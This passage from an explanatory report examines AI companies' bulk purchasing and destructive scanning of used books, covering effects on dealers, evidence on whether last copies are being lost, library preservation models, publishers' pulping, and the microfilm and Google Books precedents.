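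Pappelbaum (2026) suggests in *Scharf auf AI* that a book's usefulness as training material could start to affect its price, along with rarity, collectors' interest and readers' demand. He leaves open whether a permanent market will develop. He also says that a used specialist book often costs only a few euros, which helps explain why buying can be cheaper than negotiating licences with publishers. Brown's sales averaged far more than that, so small dealers' obscure stock is probably more expensive than what AI companies bought from the mass resellers.

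It is risky to treat training value as a lasting part of a book's price. A signed book stays in demand after a sale because other collectors want it, but an AI developer has no further use for a title once it has a good scan. If ten developers wanted the same monograph, they would need at most ten copies, and a dealer can't tell how many of them already have it. A book that sells for $40 in June could be unsellable again in July.

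This would also explain why DuPont's boom ended. The orders dried up after two months, although she had done nothing to discourage them except raise her prices, which had not stopped them. The buyer may have taken everything in her stock that was on its list. It may also have run out of money, changed suppliers or moved to another marketplace. If the first explanation is right, each shop would get a burst of orders and then very little, and reports of the boom would keep appearing for months as the orders reached new shops.

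Brown expects the bulk buying to end soon, once the large companies have all the books they need. That is plausible for the biggest American developers, which have been buying the longest. The buying could last longer if companies in other countries build their own collections. The request to ship 3,001 books to China suggests that at least one buyer may be doing this. The buying could also stop suddenly if another US court rejected Judge Alsup's reasoning on purchased books.

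How dealers fare once the orders stop depends on how they spend the money. A shop that sold 2,000 unwanted books at full price has cash and empty shelves, and is better off even if no bulk buyer returns. Payne's revenue would fall back to about its 2025 level, which was enough to keep him in business. DuPont would again have to pay two assistants from ordinary sales, after a year in which those sales were poor. The dealers most at risk are those who assume the orders will last and buy more obscure academic books to fill them. They would be competing with resellers who know far better which books are still wanted for scanning, and could end up with more books they can't sell.

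Brown and Stypeck are more concerned about their customers than about the orders. Stypeck thinks the books' new purpose may be "totally contradictory to the longevity of my business". Brown fears that AI will take the jobs of the professionals who buy most of his books. It is too early to test either prediction, and a fall in sales to lawyers or engineers would be hard to attribute to AI because e-books had been replacing printed reference works for years before the first bulk order.

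## Whether books are becoming scarcer and last copies are being lost

When Brown sold the cheapest copy of a children's book on AbeBooks, the next customer had to pay more. If it had been the only copy there, the next customer couldn't have bought one on the site, though dozens of libraries might still have had the book. Even a book that no shop or library has may survive in somebody's attic. Reports that AI companies are making books "disappear" rarely make clear which of these situations they describe. The bulk orders have probably made some obscure books harder to buy. There is much less reason to think they have changed what readers can find in libraries, and no specific book is known to have lost its last copy to scanning.

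### Buying, borrowing and survival

The number of listings for an old book on AbeBooks or Biblio is a poor guide to the number of copies. Dealers often list one copy on several sites, and some resellers advertise books they don't own, then order them from another shop when a customer pays. Other shops never put most of their stock online. Marketplaces also don't publish records of past listings, so if a search finds nothing, the reader can't tell whether a bulk buyer recently took the only copy for sale or whether nobody had offered one for years.

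A reader needs a union catalogue to find a library copy. The largest, the library cooperative OCLC's WorldCat, has gaps. *The Proportion of NUC Pre-56 Titles Represented in OCLC WorldCat* randomly sampled entries from a 754-volume printed catalogue of works published before 1956 and found that 27.8% were missing from WorldCat.

Catalogues also list books that are no longer there. *A Model to Determine Optimal Numbers of Monograph Copies for Preservation* (Bogus et al.) cites a check of more than 316,000 books at over fifty libraries, in which staff could account for 97%. In an earlier Ohio study, reported in *Last Copies* (Connaway, O'Neill and Prabha, 2006), libraries had lost, mislaid or discarded 12% of a sample of 1,935 books published between 1851 and 1939.

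WorldCat's coverage is weaker outside North America. Connaway and colleagues advise treating a single listed copy of a foreign book as the "last North American copy", since libraries in the country of publication may have several more. Many of the 2026 orders were for German books, so anyone checking whether these were last copies would have to search German catalogues too.

No catalogue covers private homes, so nobody can be certain that a book is extinct. The best protection is legal deposit, the duty of publishers to give copies of new books to national libraries. The Royal Literary Fund's *Shelf Life* presents it as the safeguard against the routine destruction of unsold books. But it works only if the publisher sends the book and the library keeps it. Switzerland, where dealers received some of the bulk orders, has no national deposit law, and its national library relies on agreements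 with publishers. Universities often file theses in their own libraries without publishing them. A village history society that prints 200 copies of a book, or an anglers' club that prints a pamphlet, may never have heard of legal deposit. Such small publications are also the most likely to be missing from union catalogues and online listings, so a reader can search them all and still not know whether a pamphlet survives.

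A text can survive the loss of one of its editions. Connaway and colleagues cite Tobias Smollett's novel *The Expedition of Humphry Clinker*, which exists in 43 catalogued versions with almost the same words. Twelve of those, including one published in Manchester in 1841, were each held by a single library, but 371 libraries had the novel in some version. A fire could destroy the only recorded copy of the Manchester edition without putting the novel at risk. A local history that was printed only once has no other edition to preserve its text.

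### If every buyer takes one copy

An AI developer needs only one copy of each title, which limits the damage it can do. If *k* developers each buy and destroy one copy of a title, they can eliminate it only if *k* or fewer copies remain and all of them are for sale.

Suppose there are five buyers. The table applies the rule to three imaginary titles, and all the numbers are invented.

| Invented title | Copies in libraries | Copies for sale | Copies in private homes | For sale after five buyers | Left anywhere |
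|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common novel | 1,200 | 400 | 48,400 | 395 | 49,995 |
| Specialised monograph | 40 | 3 | 57 | 0 | 97 |
| Local pamphlet | 2 | 1 | None known | 0 | 2 |

Nobody looking for the novel would notice a difference. The monograph is no longer for sale, and two of the five buyers could not get a copy, but a reader can still consult it in any of 40 libraries. The pamphlet has fewer than five copies, so it is at risk under the rule. It survives because two of its three copies were not for sale. If all three had been in shops, the buyers could have destroyed every one.

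The rule assumes that each buyer stops after one copy. A company with poor records might buy the same title three times, and five such companies could destroy 15 copies. Amazon's Las Vegas site checks for duplicates, which prevents a second scan. But the check doesn't save the second copy if rejected books don't go back to their vendors, and one worker doubted that they do. A hardback and a paperback of the same book have different ISBNs, so a company working through a list of ISBNs could buy both.

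More buyers would also raise the limit, and nobody knows how many there are. But if 50 buyers each took one copy of the imaginary monograph, 50 of its 100 copies would remain. The buyers would only keep it off the market for longer, by taking copies as private owners or their heirs sold them.

The count of three known copies of the pamphlet is the least reliable number in the table. Twenty more might be lying in drawers around the district, in which case five buyers can't eliminate it. Or the catalogue may be wrong about the two library copies. At the Ohio study's 12% rate, and if losses at different libraries are independent, both copies would be missing for about 144 of every 10,000 such pamphlets (1.4%). A dealer who checked the catalogue before selling one of those would conclude that the sale was harmless.

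### How many titles are that scarce

Many catalogued items are held by only one library. Connaway and colleagues report that in January 2005, 24 million of WorldCat's 54 million records (44%) were for items held by a single member library. Bogus et al. cite another analysis from the same period in which the share was about 36%, probably lower because it covered only printed books and grouped editions of the same work. In that analysis, about a quarter of titles had ten or more copies, and 1.2% had more than 500.

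These figures leave out every copy in private hands, and most of the library copies are not for sale, so five buyers could not wipe out more than a third of all books. The percentages also overstate how many titles are down to their last copy, as Connaway and colleagues found when they examined the collections of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee.

WorldCat listed Vanderbilt as the only holder of 23,267 of the roughly 1.5 million items in the university's collection. The researchers removed anything dated 1995 or later, since other libraries might not have catalogued their copies yet, and then manuscripts, which were nearly all theses. That left 8,589 books, about 0.6% of the collection. German, French and Spanish books made up 61% of these, and many probably had other copies in Europe or Latin America. Some apparently unique items turned out to be duplicate records of books that other libraries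 also had.

Only 8% of the 8,589 books had been published in Tennessee, which is surprising if last copies are mostly local history. Bogus et al. describe much of the scarce material in WorldCat as locally produced ephemera, meaning leaflets and other items people usually throw away. Both findings may be right, because a university that has collected foreign scholarship for decades will have different unique books from a county library, which is also less likely to have catalogued its pamphlets in WorldCat.

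Vanderbilt's unique holdings were also old, with a median publication date of 1928, compared with 1970 for the whole collection. At least half of them were therefore published four decades or more before ISBNs were introduced. Pamphlets made up 30% of the unique holdings, compared with 10% of the whole collection. If Vanderbilt is typical, buyers working from lists of ISBNs will miss most of the books that have only one library copy, though they could still buy the newer ones.

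### How many copies a title needs to survive

A title with several library copies can still die out slowly, as the copies go missing or fall apart. Bogus et al. built a model to estimate how many copies libraries should keep. A copy counts as surviving if it is on the shelf now, if the catalogue record describes the right book, if nobody loses it in the meantime, and if it is still in usable condition at the end. For a 50-year-old book that stays on an open shelf for another 50 years, their figures give:

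0.97 × 0.999 × 0.9999⁵⁰ × 0.63 ≈ 0.61

The last number, the chance that the book is still usable, matters most, because paper and bindings deteriorate much faster than libraries lose books. Each copy has a 39% chance of being unusable in 50 years, so the chance that all *n* copies will be unusable is 0.39 to the power *n*. The chance that at least one will be usable is therefore 61% with one copy, 85% with two and 94% with three. Losing one of 40 copies makes no practical difference.

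The researchers chose a survival target of 99.8%, which means losing one title in 500. To meet it over 50 years, a 50-year-old book needs seven copies on open shelves, or five in a cool, dry storage building. Over 100 years, it needs ten on open shelves but still five in storage. These estimates are conservative because the model counts any book in poor condition as unusable, even if it could be repaired. But they hold only if libraries don't discard the copies they are counting on.

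Estimates like these depend heavily on the assumed rate of loss. Hanging Together's *Safety in numbers* describes an earlier model by Yano, designed for journals, in which two copies in closed storage and ten elsewhere were enough for 100 years. In the model's worst case, with a 5% annual chance of losing each copy over two centuries, the number of copies needed rose to 197,064.

Libraries in the United States and Canada have begun to register promises to keep particular books. Bogus, Frick and colleagues (2024), in *Stewarding the Collective Collection*, counted about 100.5 million catalogue records for printed books in those two countries. For 86% of them, no library had registered a promise to keep a copy. Of the rest, 55% had only one promised copy. Books published between 1960 and 1990, as many of those in the bulk orders were, were the best protected, but only 17% to 18% of these had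 a promised copy. Many of the promises will expire in the next five to 25 years.

These figures mean that most libraries remain free to discard their copies, often without knowing how many others exist. When the Partnership for Shared Book Collections' *Best Practices for Scarce Copies* first set out guidance for member libraries, counting the members' total holdings of any one title was still an "aspirational goal". But a library may keep a book for a century without promising to, so the figures do not mean that 86% of titles are in danger.

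Bulk buying could eventually affect even libraries that have not sold any books. Libraries often look for second-hand replacements for lost books, and Bogus et al. point out that replacements are hard to find several years after publication. If scanning companies have bought the last three copies of the monograph on the market, a library that loses its copy in 2035 may not be able to replace it. That would matter a great deal if only two other library copies remained, but hardly at all if there were still 39.

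### How many books are destroyed without AI

Publishers destroy far more books than AI companies are known to have bought. *Les chiffres de l'édition 2023-2024*, a statistical report by the French publishers' association SNE, says that publishers pulped an average of 25,000 tonnes of unsold books a year in 2021 and 2022, or 13% of the weight that distributors shipped to shops. That is about 62 million books a year, assuming 400 grams a book. Even if the German dealer's estimate of three million bulk-ordered books worldwide is right, French publishers pulped that many every two and a half weeks.

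Returns from shops are the main cause. Using the same survey, the Syndicat de la librairie française's *Améliorer sa marge en optimisant ses retours, ses achats et son stock* (2024) reported that publishers pulped 68% of returned books by weight in 2022. A study for the Independent Publishers Guild's *Returns, printing and sustainability* found that 70% to 90% of returns in Britain are also pulped, usually because the books are unlikely to sell and take up warehouse space.

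The totals are uncertain. French newspapers reporting on a study by the research group Le Basic wrote that one new book in four, or 142 million a year, was sent for pulping. If those books weighed 25,000 tonnes, each would weigh about 176 grams, which is too light for an average book. The newspapers' higher figure may include stock that publishers destroy in their own warehouses, which SNE's rate leaves out. In Britain, the Royal Literary Fund says that 77 million books were pulped in 2009 and that nobody seems to have counted since.

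Pulping on this scale shows that destroying books is ordinary, but the number of books destroyed is a poor measure of scarcity. A publisher that pulps 5,000 unsold copies of a thriller leaves thousands in homes, shops and libraries. A buyer who takes one copy each of 5,000 local histories destroys the same number and could do much more damage. SNE's *Les Chiffres de l'édition 2025-2026* gives the average first printing of a new French title as 6,849 copies. Ten buyers taking one copy each would remove about 0.15% of such a printing, but more than 3% of a local history printed in 300 copies, and a far larger share of the few for sale at any one time.

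Publishing can also make a book scarce from the start. Publishers may pulp part of their stock of a title or all of it. According to *Qu'est-ce que le pilon ?* (2018), a French guide to pulping, the books pulped entirely are usually commercial failures, books tied to passing news and editions that a newer one has replaced. Digital Printer's *A leaner book publishing sector would be a greener one* cites a Publishers Association figure that about 60,000 of the 86,000 or so books published in Britain in one year sold no more than 20 copies. Some of those may have sold more later or through uncounted channels. But if a publisher pulps all its remaining stock of such a title, about 20 copies survive, along with any in deposit libraries, which leaves the book nearly scarce enough to be at risk before any AI company orders a copy.

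Libraries reduce the number of copies too. According to *Everything Not Saved Will Be Lost*, many are cutting their printed collections and directing readers to shared copies or digital versions. This is reasonable for a book that hundreds of libraries have. But several libraries could discard a scarcer book in the same year, each relying on a catalogue that still lists the others' copies.

A book that a library discards may reach a scanning contractor through a reseller, so the library shares responsibility for what happens to it. Before 2024, the reseller might have stored the same book until a reader bought it, or pulped it. AI buying makes a difference when a reader would eventually have bought the book, and nobody has measured how often that is the case.

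### Whether anyone has destroyed a last copy

The most alarming reports were about very old books. The summary line on Udinmwen's article said AI was "killing centuries-old book volumes that survived wars". If that had happened to a unique book, there would probably be a record, because antiquarian dealers normally describe such books individually, often with photographs. The title of a lost book would be enough for a librarian to start checking, but none has emerged. In late October, SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable sources for the story that companies were shredding the last surviving copies of 18th-century texts. Kiowa County Press also noted that nobody had verified the social media stories about rare items sold to AI firms.

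The books that sellers have named offer little support for the claim that last copies are being lost. The copy of Brown's *Tubby and the Poo-Bah* was the cheapest of several for sale. Floreani's guide to Texas civil procedure was only 14 years old. Bransford (2026), in *Amazon destroying rare books to train AI (This week in books)*, relied on the shipment that 404 Media tracked, but the title of that book is not public. Derek Walker, the Edinburgh dealer, had sold the only known copy of an 18th-century edition, but he mentioned it to explain how serious such a loss would be, not to report one.

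Buyers who work from ISBNs will miss most antiquarian books, which is consistent with Anthropic's denial, but they can still find scarce books from the past fifty years. Book Haven's pamphlet on the Waitomo Caves and the South African dealer's local histories are much more likely to be last copies than anything in the headlines, because few people kept such publications and libraries often missed them. But a dozen libraries in New Zealand or South Africa may also hold them. Both possibilities are guesses without the titles and a count of surviving copies.

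*AI Industry's "Hoard-and-Destroy" Practice of Bulk Acquiring and Destroying Physical Books* (2026), a letter from Demand Progress Education Fund to the US Federal Trade Commission, cites reports that intermediaries are buying out-of-print titles with few surviving copies. But it acknowledges that the public record does not establish how often the destroyed books were among the last copies, and that nobody outside the companies can find out. It cites no confirmed case of a last copy being destroyed, though one would have supported its call for an investigation.

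Goldin goes further and argues that nobody can prove or trace a loss because there is no record of which titles the companies took. That is true of public records, but Anthropic has a private catalogue, Amazon presumably has one too, and dealers have their order histories. Even with those lists, researchers would struggle to assess pamphlets that no library ever catalogued.

The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that companies are not destroying unique antiquarian books in large numbers, because dealers, collectors and librarians track such books and would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about modern pamphlets and small local histories. If a shop sold the last copy of one for $12 to a company that scanned it, the seller would have had no reason to think it was unique, and no library would have missed it. Such a loss would go unnoticed, but that is not evidence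 that one has occurred.

So many books are involved that a few losses are hard to rule out. If buyers took three million books and one in a million was the last copy of its title, three titles would be lost. At one in 10,000, the number would be 300. Both rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

Dealers could narrow the range without help from AI companies by pooling their order histories and having a librarian look up 400 randomly chosen titles. At five minutes each, this would take about 33 hours. If none was a last copy, the true rate among those dealers' sales would probably be below 0.75%, by the usual statistical rule for a sample with no cases. At that rate, three million books could still include as many as 22,500 lost titles, so showing that losses were rare would require a much larger sample.

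## What librarians and preservationists say a scan cannot replace

Nobody outside the scanning companies can list the books they have destroyed. The librarian Hana Lee Goldin thinks this sets the practice apart from every earlier kind of book destruction. In an August 2026 essay for Card Catalog, a newsletter about judging information in the age of AI, she writes that book destruction has changed character twice before, each time because copying technology changed. Armies, churches, censors and mobs destroyed books in public. Institutions also lost books slowly through neglect, such as a leaking roof, but anyone who looked could see the damage. A company that buys through intermediaries leaves only ordinary sales records, a private scan and waste paper.

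Goldin's main concern is verification. Suppose a company scans and pulps the last copy of a village history, and a chatbot later summarises it. A reader who doubts the summary can't check it against the book, because the only remaining text is in a file the company doesn't share. The argument is sound for such a book, but nobody has identified one. If a library still holds a copy, the reader can check the summary by visiting or requesting an interlibrary loan.

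Goldin goes too far in writing that the silence around Anthropic's programme has no precedent. French publishers pulp tens of millions of books a year without announcing the titles, and libraries often discard books without telling the public. The novelist Nicholson Baker complained about this in *Double Fold* (2001), an attack on American libraries that had microfilmed books and newspapers and thrown away the originals. He recommended that publicly funded libraries publish lists of their discards.

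Even a complete list of titles would leave out part of the loss, because two copies of the same book can differ in ways that matter to historians.

### What a copy holds besides its text

The poet Anne Spencer's 1951 edition of Shakespeare's complete works has two syllabi for Shakespeare courses taped inside its back cover. *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026), a policy note from the Association of Research Libraries, which represents large North American libraries, includes a photograph of them. A biographer could learn something from Spencer's copy that no other copy holds, though nobody needs it to read *Hamlet*. An operator who cut up the book and scanned only the printed pages would throw the syllabi away with the cover.

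Many used books carry small traces of their owners. SmarterArticles lists bookplates, signatures, library stamps and the codes that booksellers pencil inside covers. Historians call these marks provenance evidence because they show where a book has been. German libraries still use them to identify books that the Nazis stole from Jewish owners.

Notes in the margins can show how people read a book. The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent about thirty years examining some 600 surviving copies of the first two editions of Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, which argued that the Earth goes round the Sun. He learned from the notes which astronomers had studied the book, which parts interested them, and how teachers' comments passed to their students. He could not have learned this from a single clean copy, even though it would have contained the whole text.

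The printed words can differ between copies too. Early printers often corrected mistakes while the press was running, then bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together. The scholar Charlton Hinman found hundreds of such differences when he compared more than fifty copies of the 1623 First Folio, the first collected edition of Shakespeare's plays. IFLA's *Guidelines for Planning the Digitization of Rare Book and Manuscript Collections* (2014), written by the rare books section of the international library federation, therefore treats most books from the era of hand printing as unique items. It tells libraries to record which copy they scanned, so that later readers don't mistake one copy's wording for the whole edition's.

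The bibliographer G. Thomas Tanselle argued in *The Latest Forms of Book-Burning* that microfilming programmes had wrongly placed the "text" above the "book", and that destroying the books could lead to the loss of texts as well. If a library films one copy of an edition and other libraries then discard theirs, any wording that appeared only in the discarded copies is lost.

A book's binding and paper also provide evidence. A cheap cloth cover or a leather one may show what kind of reader the publisher or owner had in mind, and a watermark can help date a sheet or expose a forgery. IFLA advises libraries to photograph a rare book from cover to cover, including the spine, edges, blank pages and insides of the covers, with a ruler to show the size and a colour chart to check the colours. It notes that capturing watermarks usually requires a separate process.

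A company that wants words for training has no reason to do most of this, but its scans may still hold more than the words. According to Judge Alsup's fair use order, Anthropic turned each book it scanned into a PDF with page images and searchable text, including the covers for paperbacks. The table shows what is likely to survive when a company keeps such images and when it keeps only the extracted text.

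| Part of the copy | If page images survive | If only the text survives |
|---|---|---|
| Printed words | Kept | Kept, with some recognition errors |
| Notes in the margins | Mostly kept, unless the cut removes them | Usually lost or garbled |
| Bookplates and signatures | Kept if someone scans the pages they are on | Mostly lost |
| Pictures and page design | Kept, perhaps without accurate colour | Lost |
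| Binding and sewing | Lost, apart from any image of the cover | Lost |
| Paper and watermarks | Mostly lost | Lost |

### Which copies matter as objects

Losing the binding matters little for most of the books in the bulk orders. A modern printer produces thousands of nearly identical copies, so a historian who wants to study the paper or cover of a 2012 guide to Texas civil procedure can use another one. A copy is harder to replace if an owner has changed it, the printing was very small, or the other copies no longer survive.

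An important owner can make even a common modern book irreplaceable. Brown could hold back his copy of *Futuria Fantasia* because he knew about Ray Bradbury's inscription. Mass resellers identify books by their barcodes, which are the same on a clean copy and one full of a scholar's notes. Marked copies of ordinary books are therefore probably at greater risk in a reseller's warehouse than on an antiquarian dealer's shelf.

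Anthropic repeated its assurance about rare books to BBC News, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), but the assurance doesn't clearly cover books like Spencer's Shakespeare. Spencer's copy came from an edition that probably wasn't rare, and a buyer checking only the title and date would have had no reason to set it aside.

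Librarians also know they can't always tell in advance what will matter. The *Guidelines on the Selection and Transfer of Materials from General Collections* (2008), from the US Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), start from the observation that nearly every library owns ordinary material that becomes rare or historically important with time. The best-known case is the Cairo geniza, a store of worn-out documents in a medieval synagogue. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* essay on *Double Fold* recounts that scholars first prized the manuscripts of famous thinkers. A generation or two later, others used the receipts, contracts and IOUs to write a social history of medieval Jews in Egypt.

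That history is a good reason to keep a range of dull material, but not every copy of everything. The geniza papers were mostly unique, while a textbook may survive in hundreds of libraries. Storage costs money, and a library that keeps fifty copies of the textbook has less room for a pamphlet nobody else owns. Libraries have long had written criteria for these choices. CLIR's *Selection for Preservation Criteria from RLG, Cornell, and Harvard* reproduces a list that a Research Libraries Group committee drew up after consulting documents including the US National Archives' paper on "intrinsic value" and the New York Public Library's rules for keeping items permanently in their original format.

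IFLA's summary gives a much firmer instruction, "Never discard the original collections after digitization", because a digital copy can't provide everything a reader learns from the physical one. The guidelines concern rare books, manuscripts and other special collections, so they offer good support for protecting Spencer's Shakespeare but little for the view that a company does cultural harm whenever it cuts up a common paperback.

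Some book lovers see no harm in destroying a book to scan it. *Confessions of a Book Killer* (Kenyon Review, 2013) recounts, with little remorse, destroying a book called *Microphotography* only to get a version that was easier to read. Ken Gloss, the Boston bookseller, takes a similar view. This position is reasonable when other copies survive, but it gets weaker as the number of copies falls.

### Microfilm and the dispute over *Double Fold*

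Librarians argued about destroying books to copy them long before AI companies began doing it. From the 1930s, American librarians used microfilm, which stores tiny photographs of pages on reels, because bound newspapers took up enormous amounts of space and the wood-pulp paper that publishers had adopted in the 19th century turned yellow and brittle. Loose pages are easier to film than bound ones, so librarians often had the bindings cut off. According to the Kenyon Review, Baker described this as routine in the middle of the 20th century. Many libraries then threw the paper away because they had the film.

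The programmes grew in the late 1980s, when the US government began paying for a plan to film about three million brittle books over twenty years. In *Double Fold*, Baker, who opposed the programmes, estimated that American libraries had discarded some 975,000 books, worth about $39 million, as a result of microfilming. That is about $40 a book, less than half the average price of the four books Brown believes he sold to AI companies.

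The AI programmes have worked much faster. The libraries' plan to film three million books in twenty years meant 12,500 a month. Anthropic's proposal to scanning companies went as high as two million in six months, or about 333,000 a month, nearly 27 times as many. Both figures are from plans, and libraries didn't discard every book they filmed, but at the faster rate there would be little time to notice a mistake in the choice of books.

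Much of Baker's attack concerned the double-fold test, which gave the book its title. A librarian folded the corner of a page one way, then the other, and counted the double folds until the corner broke off. A low count marked the book as brittle. Baker objected that readers turn pages and don't crease them, and in his own experiment a page that failed the test survived a great deal of turning. If he was right, libraries had thrown away books that people could have kept reading for decades.

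Readers debating the review on Astral Codex Ten defended the librarians' test. They pointed out that the experiment undermines it only if libraries used it to decide which books were no longer usable. If libraries used it to decide which books to treat first, a book that breaks after one fold should still be treated before one that breaks after ten, even if both are readable today. This is a persuasive defense of the test, but it doesn't justify discarding a book after filming it.

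The same disagreement affects modern estimates of how many copies libraries need. The survival model discussed earlier counts any book in poor condition as unusable, but Baker would have counted many of those books as survivors. A fragile copy that a careful reader can still open is far more useful than no copy, especially if it is the last one.

The fullest reply to Baker came from Richard Cox, who taught archivists at the University of Pittsburgh and published *Vandals in the Stacks?* in 2002. Cox argued that no library system can keep every original, that choosing what to keep is central to librarians' and archivists' work, and that Baker had treated a hard problem of money and space as vandalism. Microfilm also let distant readers use newspapers that only a few libraries had kept. These are strong arguments for making copies and discarding some duplicates, but they are weaker where many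 libraries relied on the same film and nobody made sure that one good set of originals survived.

People also disagreed about when the discarding ended. One participant in the Astral Codex Ten discussion remembered hearing in 1980 that it had stopped in the 1950s, while Baker said it continued into the 1990s. Baker is more likely to be right, because the recollection is second-hand and the federal money for filming came after 1980.

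Professional advice later moved towards Baker's position. IFLA's 2014 guidelines say that unbinding a volume for any kind of reproduction is "no longer considered a best practice". That advice would apply to a librarian who cut up a rare book to scan it faster, but AI companies are not libraries and have never agreed to follow it.

Librarians microfilmed the newspapers and books so that people could keep reading them, and they gave readers access to the reels. An AI company scans books for its own use, so the public loses a paper copy without gaining a scan it can consult.

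### Google Books and the value of a second chance

Google borrowed books from libraries, photographed them and gave them back, and by 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million. Goldin contrasts Anthropic's guillotines with Google's "machines engineered to turn pages gently". Anthropic hired Tom Turvey from the same Google project.

Google's method was less mechanical than that phrase suggests, since people did much of the page-turning, and their fingers appear in some of the published scans. The patent behind the story covers a system that uses infrared cameras to measure the curve of an open page so that software can flatten the image.

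Google's scans also contain blurred pages, missing pages and large maps photographed folded. But if the library still has the book, a reader can ask it to photograph the map again. Baker had complained of similar faults in microfilmed newspapers, including gaps, illegible pages and colour illustrations turned black and white. Libraries that had discarded the newspapers couldn't correct the faults.

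IFLA's procedures depend on staff being able to return to the original after scanning. Staff inspect each item before and after it is scanned and compare its parts with the catalogue description. They then check the finished images, rephotograph bad ones and insert any that are missing. A library can trust the copy only after these checks. IFLA also warns that some automated equipment designed for mass digitisation may damage rare and fragile books, so even a method that normally leaves bindings intact isn't suitable for every book.

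After destructive scanning, anyone who finds a fault in the scan has to look for another copy of the book. Cottrill Research's *This Is Troubling* points out that nobody could reassemble a book from the mixed pages at Amazon's Las Vegas site. The company can buy another copy of a common book, but if it scanned the last copy, any error in the scan is permanent.

### Whether a training scan is good enough to preserve a book

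A scan that works very well for training an AI model can still be poor for preservation. If a sheet feeder missed one page in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, a 300-page book would have about a 3% chance of lacking at least one page, and about 59,000 of two million such books would be incomplete. The missing pages would make almost no difference to a model trained on the rest, but they could matter a great deal to somebody looking for one family in the only surviving history of a village.

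Software may read the flat, loose pages used in destructive scanning more accurately than the curved pages of a bound book, so a careful operator could produce a better record of the words than Google did. But a company has little commercial reason to check for missing pages, unfold every map or record a reader's notes, and nobody outside the company can inspect the result.

A preservation copy also needs care after scanning. IFLA recommends high-resolution colour images, a link to the catalogue record, regular checks that the files still work, and copies stored in different places. Microfilm at least belonged to institutions whose job was to keep it, whereas Anthropic would have no duty to offer its scans to a library first if it went bankrupt or decided that they had become a legal risk.

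The experience with microfilm therefore applies only partly to AI scanning. Where other copies survive, a poor training scan does readers no harm, because nobody relies on it to preserve the book. If the paper copy was the last one, the scan becomes the preservation copy by accident, with faults its maker had no reason to correct.

### What library organisations said in 2026

Goldin's essay deals directly with the destruction, which is unusual. Most statements library organisations made about AI in 2026 concerned other problems, and several came out before the July reports.

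ARL's April policy note is about AI companies' interest in the collections that libraries still hold. Some companies overload library websites with automated programs, while others propose partnerships to digitise material. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill cut malicious requests by 81% in a week by detecting and blocking the programs' search patterns. The note ends by warning that libraries might one day be "the only home of original sources", because AI produces a growing share of online content. That is an argument for keeping paper, although the note doesn't mention companies that buy and shred books.

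Library organisations also have reasons not to attack the legal basis of Anthropic's programme. ARL cites a statement that training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use. The statement comes from the Library Copyright Alliance, whose members include ARL and the American Library Association. Libraries rely on fair use for their own digitisation and research. They could still object to the destruction of scarce books, but would have to do so on preservation grounds.

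The American Library Association's governing council set up a 30-member working group on AI in 2025. *ALA Council adopts Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) announced the result on 16 July, just before news of the bulk orders spread. The association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) advises librarians on privacy, staffing, energy use and what to ask suppliers. Its recommendations on collections cover whether to acquire AI-written books, but not where a library's discarded books end up. The association doesn't appear to have issued a separate statement on destructive scanning since then. That may reflect timing as much as indifference, since the group wrote its guidance before most librarians had heard of the orders.

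Rare Book School, which teaches the history of books as physical objects at the University of Virginia, raised a concern closer to Goldin's about verification. The school's *A Protocol to Protect Cultural Collections in the Age of AI* warns that some models can "deracinate information from its sources", so readers no longer see where an answer came from. The school endorsed a protocol by the university's librarian, Leo S. Lo, for protecting unique collections when archives work with AI companies. Such a protocol can help an archive set terms for its own material, but it gives the archive no say over used books that a company buys from a shop.

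The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has warned about cultural loss more generally. In June, *Internet Archive warns of “historical oblivion” as archivists lose ground* reported on the new edition of the Archive's book *Vanishing Culture*, which attributes gaps in the public record to long copyright terms and obsolete media. The Archive doesn't appear to have commented on the shredding. In Canada, APLA, the library association for the Atlantic provinces, reposted a Globe and Mail column about what would be lost if a company destroyed the final copy of a little-known biography or the history of a vanished town. The column conceded that "we're not talking about the Book of Kells here". The repost is not a policy statement by the association.

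In the spring, *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) introduced a plan for a library-led collection of digitised books, which would give some AI developers an alternative to cutting up books. The plan came out of a year of workshops with librarians, authors, publishers and others. The collection would draw on scans that research libraries already hold, so nobody would have to destroy another copy to obtain the text. But it is mainly for academic and non-profit AI projects, and when Cohen and a colleague first proposed the idea in 2024, they left open whether fair use would also cover commercial developers. It also can't yet supply many of the obscure books that bulk buyers seem to want most, because they have never been digitised. Libraries could photograph those books and keep the originals, as Google's partners did, if somebody paid for the slower work.

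## Who can read the scans, and what regulators have been asked to do

Nobody outside the AI companies can read the scans they have made, mainly because of copyright. If an author published a book in 1985 and died in 2010, the book usually stays in copyright until the end of 2080 in both the United States and the European Union. Until then, a company would need the copyright owner's permission to put its scan online, even if the publisher had closed and no paper copy was left. Buyers who choose books by ISBN mostly take those printed since about 1970, so nearly all of their scans are of books still in copyright.

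Anthropic also has a legal reason to keep its files private. According to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge Alsup found the library of scanned books to be fair use overall because Anthropic had not redistributed the files. If the company opened the library to readers, it would lose that ruling's protection. The order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California shows that Anthropic's own engineers could open any book in the collection. It also describes plans for better search tools for the company's researchers.

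HathiTrust, a digital library shared by American universities, shows how much access the law allows. Anyone can search the full text of its scans, many of which came from Google. For a book in copyright, the search gives only the page numbers where the words appear, but this tells a reader which book to request from a library. Member libraries also use the scans to serve people who can't read print and keep them as a backup in case a book is lost. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the search and the access for print-disabled readers were fair use.

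The Internet Archive bought books, scanned them, stored the paper copies and lent out the scans. Publishers sued, and in September 2024 a three-judge appeals panel upheld the decision against it, as Copyhype (2024) reported. The Archive can still offer everyone books that are out of copyright.

The organisation that kept the paper books and let the public read its scans broke the law, while the one that destroyed the paper and kept its scans private did not. There is a reason for the distinction, since a scan that a library lends can replace an e-book the publisher wants to sell. Even so, it leaves a company in the best legal position when its scans are of no use to readers.

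### What a model can give back

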